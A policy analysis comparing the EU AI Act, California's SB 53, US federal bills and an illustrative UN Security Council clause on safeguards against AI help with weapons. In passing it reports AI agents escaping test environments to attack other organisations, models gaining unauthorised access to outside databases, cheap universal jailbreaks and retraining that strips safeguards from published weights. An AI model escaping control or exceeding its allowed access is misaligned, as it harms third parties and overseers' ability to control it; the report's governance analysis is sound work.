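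Evaluations have also focused on the version that ordinary customers use and have covered trusted access less consistently. This is a serious gap for a product like GPT-Rosalind, for which OpenAI relies mainly on vetting its users. The Code requires developers to describe each trusted-access version and how its safeguards differ, but a developer could do this without testing how easily an impostor might pass the vetting. Evaluating trusted access is one of GovAI's five priorities.

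GovAI also finds that the AI Office can't see enough of how developers monitor, escalate and respond to new biological findings before and after release. The June test result and the March jailbreak in the example show how this can happen. GovAI recommends defined processes for monitoring, escalation and incident reporting, and wants developers to report how well their safeguards withstand misuse.

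Developers could adopt many of the recommendations voluntarily, but some depend on new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code. The experts who led the Code's drafting asked for a review about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases.

### Open weights and developers outside the EU

The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but a model with systemic risk loses that exemption. Its developer has the same four duties under Article 55 as the developer of a hosted model.

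These duties are harder to meet once the weights are public. Under the Code, safeguards must suit the way the developer releases the model and resist fine-tuning attacks. A developer would struggle to show that its safeguards meet this standard for a model with dangerous biological knowledge, because retraining can undo data filtering at little cost. The Code could therefore prevent a developer from releasing such a model's weights, even though it does not explicitly ban the release. But signatories may consider what other available models can do, so a developer could argue that its model added little to the existing danger.

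Timing is a bigger weakness, because the AI Office may not read the Model Report until after people have copied the weights. The Code should therefore require developers to submit the full report some weeks before they publish the weights of any model that has reached a dangerous tier.

The Act also does little about people who retrain a published model. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, they generally count as the developer of a new model only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. A small retraining run that restores dangerous knowledge would fall far below that threshold. National criminal law could still apply to someone who retrained a model to help build a weapon.

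The Act applies to developers outside the EU when they place a model on the EU market, which can include offering it for download. They must also appoint a representative in the EU. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), the Commission has required OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies to provide information.

A developer that keeps its model out of the EU market has no such duties, but a pathogen made elsewhere with the model's help could still spread to Europe.

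### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. It can now demand information, obtain access to a model to evaluate it and order a developer to reduce risks, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. In serious cases, it can restrict a model's availability in the EU.

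Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for turnovers above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The AI Office sent its first information requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests were more serious than their title, "Simple request for information", suggested. A developer that ignores one or gives a misleading answer risks a fine up to the same maximum, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

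In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, Virkkunen said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions about safety, and about twenty had received questions about copyright and training data. She said the Commission had also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

All the companies replied, according to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about AI agents that had escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen complained that the companies' incident reports were incomplete and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press.

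As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have found any developer in breach of the general-purpose model rules or fined one under them, so there is no precedent yet for what counts as an adequate safeguard against CBRN misuse. Its public questions have focused on cyberattacks and loss of control, and Virkkunen has described biological weapons as a future risk.

The incidents have also raised doubts about when the Act begins to apply. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the Act might not cover an employee's use of an unreleased model to plan a biological attack, even though signatories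 to the Code promise to manage risks throughout development. Courts may have to settle the question.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to check what developers tell it. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people in July. The experts who led drafting of the safety chapter had called for 100 people in the AI safety unit. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

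In an open letter, Pour Demain and other groups have since urged EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). They object that the most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, and they want the Commission to follow up its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market.

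The AI Office awarded its contract for CBRN evaluations to a consortium led by FAR.AI. Article 92 allows the Commission to appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so specialists like these could test a model even if its developer objected. The British and American institutes, by contrast, depend on developers' cooperation. FAR.AI also publishes its own ranking of developers' safeguards and promotes its own minimum standard, so the Commission should state which criteria it uses to judge compliance.

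## What do California's SB 53 and other US measures require?

California's SB 53, the main American law on frontier AI, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report on each new model, but it lets each company choose its safeguards and decide how strong they will be. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Several proposals in Congress would go further, for example by letting officials stop a dangerous release, but none has become law.

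### Who and what SB 53 covers

SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Anyone who has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

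California's computing threshold is ten times the EU's. The Canadian company in the earlier example used 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations for its model, so it would have systemic-risk duties in Europe, but that model would not make it a frontier developer in California. Moonshot AI's open-weight Kimi K2.5 is also well below California's threshold, by Epoch AI's estimate. Someone who spends $50 retraining another company's published model also seems to fall outside the law, because the definition of a frontier developer depends on how much computing that person used.

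The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future and that California may then need further laws. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

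- provide expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the death toll and the weapons assistance as alternative conditions for a "catastrophic risk", but the statute requires both. A model's help in poisoning one household would therefore not meet the definition.

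The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore disregard the risk from a chatbot that only repeats a textbook. It can't claim the exclusion by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives the same answer, although several voluntary frameworks allow that kind of argument. Advice on why a particular user's bacterial culture keeps dying would probably count towards the risk, because no public source offers anything similar.

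### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten matters. These include how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, reviews those safeguards before deciding to release a model, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased weights from theft. The list does not mention refusal training, classifiers or customer verification. It also does not require an outside test, so a company could write that it will use outside assessors when it considers them necessary.

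Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new model, with basic information such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, report the results and describe the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can redact details to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must explain the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years.

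These duties apply to open-weight models too, because the law counts letting others copy or modify a model as deploying it. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of the risk from their internal use of frontier models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule.

Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most of the definition requires that harm has already happened. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for biology questions and nobody has used it to hurt anyone, the developer does not have to report it. The EU's Code of Practice has a similar gap.

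California's attorney general can seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish a compliant document, makes a materially false statement about its risks, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.005% of that revenue. The total could be higher for a long-running breach, since the statute does not specify how to count violations. Smaller frontier developers must also publish transparency reports, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

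### Keeping a weak promise and breaking a strong one

Suppose two large developers, Alder and Birch, are about to release equally capable models. Alder states in its framework that it will train its model to refuse weapons requests, test it on 200 questions written by its own staff and release it if it refuses at least 80%. The model refuses 83%, so Alder releases it and publishes an accurate report. A week later, someone spends less than $100 to find a universal jailbreak.

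Alder has probably complied with SB 53, because it described its safeguards, applied them and reported the result, and the law doesn't require any particular result. The attorney general could act if Alder had omitted one of the ten matters or claimed that its model was hard to jailbreak when its own tests showed otherwise. An employee who assesses risk could also warn the attorney general of a specific and substantial danger to the public, and the law would protect that employee from retaliation. But SB 53 doesn't let the attorney general order Alder to improve its safeguards.

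In its framework, Birch promises to run classifiers on every request and not to release the model until outside specialists have spent 1,000 hours attacking it. Birch falls behind schedule and releases the model after 600 hours. The specialists have found no universal jailbreak, and the model is much harder to misuse than Alder's. But Birch has broken its own framework and could face a penalty. If Birch claims in its transparency report that it completed the 1,000 hours, that false statement is another violation.

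SB 53 allows a large developer to weaken its framework, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. Birch could therefore have avoided the first violation by lowering the requirement to 500 hours the day before the release and, it seems, explaining the change up to 30 days later.

SB 53 therefore improves on a voluntary framework, because a company can no longer quietly ignore its own rules, and outsiders can see when it weakens them. But it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A cautious lawyer might now recommend edits like xAI's change from "would" to "may", because a company that says only that it "may" take a step can more easily skip it without breaking its rules.

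### Why California chose disclosure

In 2024, California's legislature passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing or enabling mass harm. Under it, the attorney general could have argued that Alder's safeguards were inadequate, even if Alder had described them accurately.

The bill would also have required safety and cybersecurity measures before training began, the ability to shut a model down completely, annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Penalties could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model that cost $100 million to train. The bill would also have made cloud companies check their customers, according to *California Just Passed the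 First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025).

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) attributes the veto to the technology industry's objections. Critics had called the bill's shutdown requirement technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. Their concern was reasonable, because developers cannot switch off copies of a published model. In his veto statement, Newsom asked for rules based on evidence of how AI capabilities were developing. The expert group that followed recommended a "trust but verify" approach in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025).

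*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report led by Scott Singer, explains this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma". Governments that regulate too early may lock in rules that do not work, but those that wait may leave the public exposed to serious harm. SB 53 is meant to produce the evidence for better rules. Companies, which have most of the technical expertise, design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims.

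This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, especially since trials of how much models help novices have given uncertain results. But SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification, because it gives no official the power to test a model or order an outside test. If Birch reported 1,000 hours of attacks when it had done only 600, California would probably depend on an employee to reveal it.

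A year after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie report concluded that some risks that had been hypothetical were now documented, citing models that had exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. It recommends that California strengthen its system for evaluating models, make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates its own development. It also lists questions officials still have to settle, such as which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework must be. Requiring more detail could at least make Alder's weakness easier to see.

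The Carnegie report calls SB 53 a critical first step and says more should follow. The report discloses that two people who worked on the report have since joined Anthropic and OpenAI, and that a third now works for the Office of Emergency Services.

### New York, Illinois and California's auditors

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 contained a safeguards duty, prohibiting developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm," and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. But the governor could negotiate substantial changes before signing it. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the enacted laws in New York, California and Illinois as built around transparency, safety frameworks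 and incident reporting, so New York's law, like SB 53, mainly requires developers to produce documents.

Illinois' SB 315 adds annual independent compliance audits, which will begin in 2028, according to a November 2026 overview of American frontier AI laws by Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie. An auditor could discover that Birch had cut its testing short even if no whistleblower came forward. But a compliance audit might not help with Alder, which kept its promises.

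According to *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, OpenAI has similarly advised California to separate yearly audits, which check whether a developer follows its published rules and legal duties, from technical assessments, which examine whether its safeguards work. Only the technical assessments would be likely to expose Alder's weak safeguards.

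California adopted laws governing AI auditors in September 2026. Lawmakers wanted to keep AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. AB 1405 will require anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law to register. Auditors may not have interests that would compromise their objectivity, and must keep their records for at least ten years. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier of state-approved "independent verification organizations."

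Neither law requires a developer to undergo an audit, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* points out. The main incentive to get one is that it may reduce the developer's legal liability if its AI causes harm.

An auditor's income can still depend on the company it examines. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the assembly member who wrote AB 1405, raised this conflict of interest in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Anthropic has suggested that evaluators be paid from a common fund run by the state, which would weaken their incentive to please any one company.

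California may soon go beyond disclosure. On 18 November 2026, Newsom published recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards for AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) reports that the state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. If the baseline covered CBRN misuse, Alder would have to meet it regardless of the commitments in its own framework. These are only recommendations, and the current law remains in force.

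### Federal proposals

The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, mostly follows the disclosure model. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It would require companies to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). It would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" (Crowell & Moring, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026). OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent reviews (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*).

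Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, described in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The bill would require developers to test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. Outside evaluators registered with the department would regularly review each developer and would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill.

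The government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, near-term disaster that would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in losses. The disaster would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to get approval from a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend the model.

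This procedure would address some of Anthropic's complaints about the suspension of Claude Fable 5, which the Commerce Department ordered by letter without involving a judge. It would also make it harder for officials to act on a suspicion they could not yet prove. The power to block would be narrower than SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk because it would not cover chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. The draft, as described, also sets no minimum for safeguards, and a model could be easy to misuse but still fall well short of posing an imminent mass-casualty risk.

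The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, comes closer to requiring safeguards. It would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to covered models before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would examine whether a model could assist with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Before deployment, the developer would generally have to implement the agency's recommendations, which could include stronger filters or customer checks.

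The NSA would have 30 days for each review, with a possible extension of another 30, which is still too short for a laboratory trial. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. This would protect companies from indefinite delay, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through without completing a review.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a document with no named author that circulated in November 2026, would give the government the most control over safeguards. Federal agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards that each level requires. These levels would be based on the US biosafety system, which requires laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous pathogens. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their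 models, and check that the safeguards matched the hazard.

Under this system, Alder could not choose the standard it had to meet. But the document leaves the hardest work to the agencies, which would have six months to publish the levels. It does not specify how officials would measure a model's hazard, or whether a given level would require particular techniques or a particular test result.

*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were also drafting a federal duty of care in September, along with a power to block unsafe models. This would revive the central idea of SB 1047 nationwide. The AI Kill Switch Act would instead require companies to keep the ability to shut down their systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain incidents. A shutdown might limit the damage from a model that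 acts on its own, but it can't stop a user from following weapon instructions they have already read.

Until Congress passes a law, federal policy rests mainly on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which nobody can enforce in court. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company.

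OpenAI's experience with outside assessors shows how much a company can limit a voluntary check. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access." The company announced its programme in November, and researchers complained that the assessors had narrow assignments, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). They also complained that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read internal staff messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

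### Would Congress override the states?

Federal law can override, or pre-empt, state law, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A December 2025 executive order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026 that effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

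Congress could restrict state AI laws much more. A draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of it, would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Anthropic's draft would also override some state laws in these areas.

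The effect depends on whether the federal rules are a minimum or a maximum. If they are a minimum, California can still add the baseline standards that Newsom's advisers recommend. If they are a maximum and require only disclosure, no US state could add such standards, and the United States would need another act of Congress before it could meet an international duty to impose safeguards.

Trahan now favours a minimum standard, and on 19 November she published an outline that would keep more protective state laws and override weaker ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by the end of the month and that Trahan may proceed without him.

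Supporters of pre-emption argue that companies cannot sensibly follow fifty different state laws. In FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*, Representative Erin Houchin warns that such a patchwork would make it harder for American companies to compete with China. This is a good reason for common definitions and reporting forms, but a weaker one for overriding the existing frontier laws, because the three main ones overlap enough that a developer could probably reuse much of its paperwork.

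Critics of strict regulation mostly accept disclosure requirements. AEI argues that transparency is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praises SB 53 for leaving room to experiment and calls SB 1047 heavy-handed. The concern that rules will become outdated applies less to a law that lets a regulator update the technical details.

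Safety groups object that disclosure leaves the most important decision to the companies. In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), FAR.AI, the Future of Life Institute and other organisations asked Congress to let the government set binding standards, require independent audits and preserve stronger state laws. The example of Alder supports the request for binding standards, because more transparency alone would not make its safeguards adequate. But the letter does not specify what the standards should require, and officials would still have to solve the measurement problems that have made safeguards hard to regulate.

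Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but Trump can veto what they pass, and his administration has so far rejected calls for more oversight. Some agreement is still possible. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, hopes for common ground on catastrophic risk, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Representative Sam Liccardo told Saxena that large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside auditing. A law limited to those two measures would extend the approach of California and Illinois nationwide, and developers would still choose their own safeguards.

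## What would the resolution say, and would states carry it out?

California's SB 53 lets Alder release a model whose safeguards anyone can break for less than $100. If a Security Council resolution required only "appropriate" safeguards, the United States could cite laws like SB 53 as compliance and change nothing. The clause below would require more. It is illustrative, and no government or organisation has proposed it.

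> The Security Council, *acting* under Chapter VII of the Charter of the United Nations,
>
> 1. *Decides* that every State shall adopt and enforce laws requiring frontier developers to test each new model before release, with its safeguards removed, for its ability to help people make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
>
> 2. *Decides* that, where a model would give material help beyond what sources other than AI models provide, or tests cannot rule this out, those laws shall require the developer to:
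> (a) train the model to refuse requests for such help, and filter requests and answers;
> (b) verify customers who seek fine-tuning, resale rights or reduced safeguards;
> (c) show, through tests that an independent body has repeated, that the safeguards withstand skilled and sustained attempts to defeat them;
>
> 3. *Decides* that States shall let a developer publish a model's weights only if the model still gives no material help after testers have retrained it;
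>
> 4. *Decides* that States may allow reduced safeguards for verified researchers who work under an institution's supervision;
>
> 5. *Decides* that each State shall apply these laws to developers that direct their work from its territory, companies that host models there and anyone who offers models to users there.

### How the clause works

The clause binds every state, including those with no frontier developer, because a company can rent servers or find customers almost anywhere. The resolution would also need a common definition of a frontier developer. If each state could choose its own numerical threshold, a government could set it just above its own companies' models. The definition should also cover anyone who trains a general-purpose model that is as capable in a relevant field as one that already needs safeguards. Otherwise, a developer whose model became dangerous four months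 after the leaders' models did could escape the duty because the leaders had since moved further ahead. The clause would not cover specialised biology tools, which states would have to regulate separately.

Every frontier model would need testing, but only those that might give material help would need the other safeguards. The clause compares that help with what sources other than AI provide, so a developer could not excuse a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's. If the results were unclear, the developer would have to add the safeguards, which would give it a reason to test well. National law would set a numerical limit on help, and a trial would have to rule out help above that limit.

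The clause combines named techniques, which even a small regulator can check for, with tests of how well they work. Customer checks would not apply to ordinary chat accounts.

The required level of protection is deliberately general. National regulators would decide how many hours a skilled team must spend attacking a model, and one might choose 100 hours and another 5,000. Resolution 1540's "appropriate effective" measures leave similar room for disagreement, although the Stimson Center notes that sharing model laws has helped countries reach a common understanding. The illustrative clause would leave less room for disagreement because every state would have to require a test, and only its difficulty would be open to dispute.

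Alder's model would clearly fail. Birch's might pass after 600 hours of attacks, if the regulator considered this enough and an independent body had repeated the important tests.

The resolution makes the exception for researchers optional, with the word "may", because some states could not yet vet a virology laboratory properly. But a cautious government could then refuse every application, leaving its scientists with the public version. The exception could not apply to published weights, since anyone who downloaded them would get the reduced safeguards too.

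### Would the AI Act or SB 53 satisfy it?

| | Illustrative clause | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has duties? | Every state, which must then regulate developers, hosts and sellers | Developers that place general-purpose models on the EU market, with stricter duties for systemic-risk models | Frontier developers, with most duties only for large ones |
| Are safeguards mandatory? | Yes, once a model might give material help | Developers must mitigate systemic risks but can choose how | No, but large developers must follow the framework they publish |
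| Who checks? | National regulators, with an independent body repeating important tests | The AI Office, which can appoint outside experts | The attorney general, who has no power under the law to test models |
| What sanction follows? | The state answers for breaching international law, and the developer faces national penalties | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and restrictions on the model | Civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation |

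The AI Act would satisfy part of the clause. It already requires developers to evaluate their most capable models and mitigate the risks, and the AI Office could decide that mitigation is inadequate without refusal training, filters and customer checks. But Article 55 doesn't mention these measures, and outside evaluation appears only in the voluntary Code. A developer could therefore challenge that reading, so it would be safer for the EU to amend the Act.

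The Act's duties for these models also seem not to apply to a developer in Paris that sells its model only outside the EU, because it would not be placing the model on the EU market. Under the clause, France would still have to regulate the developer. The EU is not a member of the UN, so each of its 27 member states would be responsible for closing such gaps, alone or with the others.

SB 53 would not satisfy the clause, because it requires neither particular safeguards nor independent tests. Even if California raised its standards, the United States would have to ensure that developers elsewhere in the country met them too. Under international law, a government cannot excuse a breach by citing its constitution's division of powers. The American AI Security Act would bring the country closer to compliance, but developers could go ahead if the National Security Agency missed its deadline,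 and the agency's review would not cover nuclear weapons.

### Based in one country, hosted in another, sold in a third

Suppose a developer directs its work from Country A, runs its model on rented servers in Country B and sells access to a university and a reseller in Country C. All three countries would have to act under the clause, but each would control a different part of the business.

Country A would have the main duty because it can question the developer's staff, inspect the model with its safeguards removed and stop the company from publishing the weights. It should require the same minimum safeguards for customers everywhere, because a user who appears to be in Country C may be in a fourth country, and a pathogen made there could spread to all four countries.

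Country B would have to stop the hosting company from running a covered model without the required safeguards. If the developer ignored its regulator at home, Country B could order the servers switched off. Country C would have to forbid the sale of a model that lacks an acceptable test report, and make the reseller check users who want fewer restrictions.

If Country A had an effective law, the other two could rely on its tests instead of repeating them. If Country A had no such law, it would be in breach, but its failure would not excuse Countries B and C from acting. This overlap would also make relocating less attractive, since a developer that moved to a permissive country would still face the rules in the countries where it hosts and sells its models.

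The resolution would have to define "based" as where people direct the model's development. If it meant where the company is registered, a developer could set up a shell company in a state with weak rules. Some companies direct their work from two countries. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company, so Britain and the United States would both have a duty and would need to agree on which takes the lead.

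For published weights, only Country A has a reliable opportunity to act, because it alone can prevent publication.

### What Resolution 1540 has achieved

Resolution 1540 shows that the Council can get almost every government to respond to a duty of this kind. It asked states for a first report within six months, and by 2022 about 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent at least one to the Council's 1540 Committee. However, a government can comply by reporting that it has no relevant law, so the total is weak evidence of how many states have effective controls.

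Fewer states participate when the task takes more work. According to the Stimson Center, 47 states, about a quarter of the membership, have submitted a voluntary national plan for carrying out the resolution. In 2020, 123 states had an official contact point for the Committee. A survey reached 105 of these contact points, and 34 replied. It found that many contact points had difficulty with reporting and did not understand their own role.

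Much of the problem is a lack of capacity. A small government may have the same few officials handling several weapons treaties, other UN resolutions and export control rules. The 1540 Committee cannot easily tell it where to begin. The committee's Group of Experts, which started with eight people in 2011, has no agreed mandate to approach a state that has not asked for help. The experts also cannot advise a government to deal with its most dangerous gap first, because the resolution formally gives all its requirements equal weight. A state therefore tends to start with whatever it already cares about or can most easily get help with.

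In 2011, the Council also asked the Committee to consider preparing a technical reference guide, but the Committee never produced one. Its members have disagreed for years about how independent the experts should be and whether they may evaluate a state's performance or only offer support. By August 2025, observers were describing the Committee as deadlocked.

Assistance has worked better where it gave governments something practical. Non-governmental organisations have drafted model laws, and the Stimson Center arranged free help from lawyers and students for Caribbean states that wanted better trade controls. Germany has run conferences since 2011 to involve companies. Some governments have also reviewed each other, as Belarus, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan did in 2017. But a peer review happens only when the states concerned ask for it, so a government with something to hide can avoid it.

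This evidence shows that a binding Council decision gets states to produce paperwork much more reliably than it gets them to enforce its requirements. It doesn't establish how many attacks the resolution has prevented, which may be impossible to measure.

### When the developers sit in a handful of states

Pathogen collections, chemical plants and ports exist in most countries, so Resolution 1540 depends on nearly every government. The safeguards duty would depend far more on the few states where frontier developers are based. If those states enforced it and 180 others did nothing, nearly all frontier models would still have safeguards, at least until a developer moved to one of the others. If every state complied except one where a leading developer was based, an attacker could use that developer's model. A committee that counted national reports, as the 1540 Committee does, could still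 show almost complete success.

This makes capacity a smaller obstacle. The United States, China and Britain can afford specialists, and a team of experts could concentrate on fewer than ten governments. The other states would mostly need a short statute, a model law to copy and access to reliable test reports. Britain has already offered to share its AI Security Institute's expertise with other countries (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

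Politics becomes a larger obstacle. States usually gain nothing by failing to secure their pathogens under Resolution 1540, but a state that enforces AI safeguards may worry that its companies will lose customers to a rival whose government enforces less. The United States and China would each want evidence that the other was complying, which an expert group could not provide if it had to wait for an invitation. A safeguards resolution would therefore need a standing power to ask home states for test results, the sort of power that has divided the 1540 Committee.

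### May the Council legislate for every state?

States normally choose whether to accept new international law by joining a treaty, but a Security Council resolution under Chapter VII of the UN Charter can bind all 193 UN members with as few as nine votes. Critics argue that the Council has this power to respond to particular threats, such as an invasion, and that it exceeds its role when it writes general rules. Any of the five permanent members can also veto an attempt to correct a rule it likes.

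India raised this objection in 2004. It was concerned that the Council was assuming "new and wider powers of legislation" and asked who would "monitor the monitors", according to the Stimson Center.

Supporters of the resolution replied that existing treaties left dangerous gaps that terrorists might exploit before governments could negotiate and ratify a new treaty. The Charter lets the Council decide what counts as a threat to peace, and does not confine it to threats from a named country. The Council had also set a precedent in 2001 by requiring all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism. As concessions, the drafters added a reference to working through regional and international organisations, stated that the text would not alter states' duties under the main weapons treaties, and attached no sanctions. The Council then adopted the resolution unanimously, with the votes of members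 such as Pakistan that had expressed doubts.

Later practice has strengthened the supporters' case. India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005 and, as a Council member in 2011, voted to renew the 1540 Committee's mandate. Nearly every government has reported under Resolution 1540 and many have passed laws to implement it, which makes it hard to argue that the Council had no power to adopt it.

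Accepting Resolution 1540, however, does not mean accepting that the Council may legislate on anything. Most states had already renounced biological and chemical weapons by treaty before 2004. No comparable treaty governs AI models, which are commercial products with mostly lawful uses. At a Council debate on 24 November 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against stretching the idea of national security too far, according to the Egyptian news site elbalad.news.

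In September, France argued that AI makes dual-use expertise in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity more accessible, which would bring the technology within the Council's remit (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026). This reasoning would suit a narrow clause, because it supports rules on CBRN misuse much better than rules on jobs or copyright. But the laboratory evidence on how much models help novices is uncertain, so opponents could say that the Council was legislating before it had established the threat.

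The Council probably has the legal power to adopt the clause. It would have a better claim to legitimacy if it first held an open debate for all UN members, as it did before adopting Resolution 1540, and made the duty expire after, say, five years unless renewed.

### What Council members said in September 2026

Britain held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023 and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The meeting of 23 September 2026, which France convened, was the first to focus on safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

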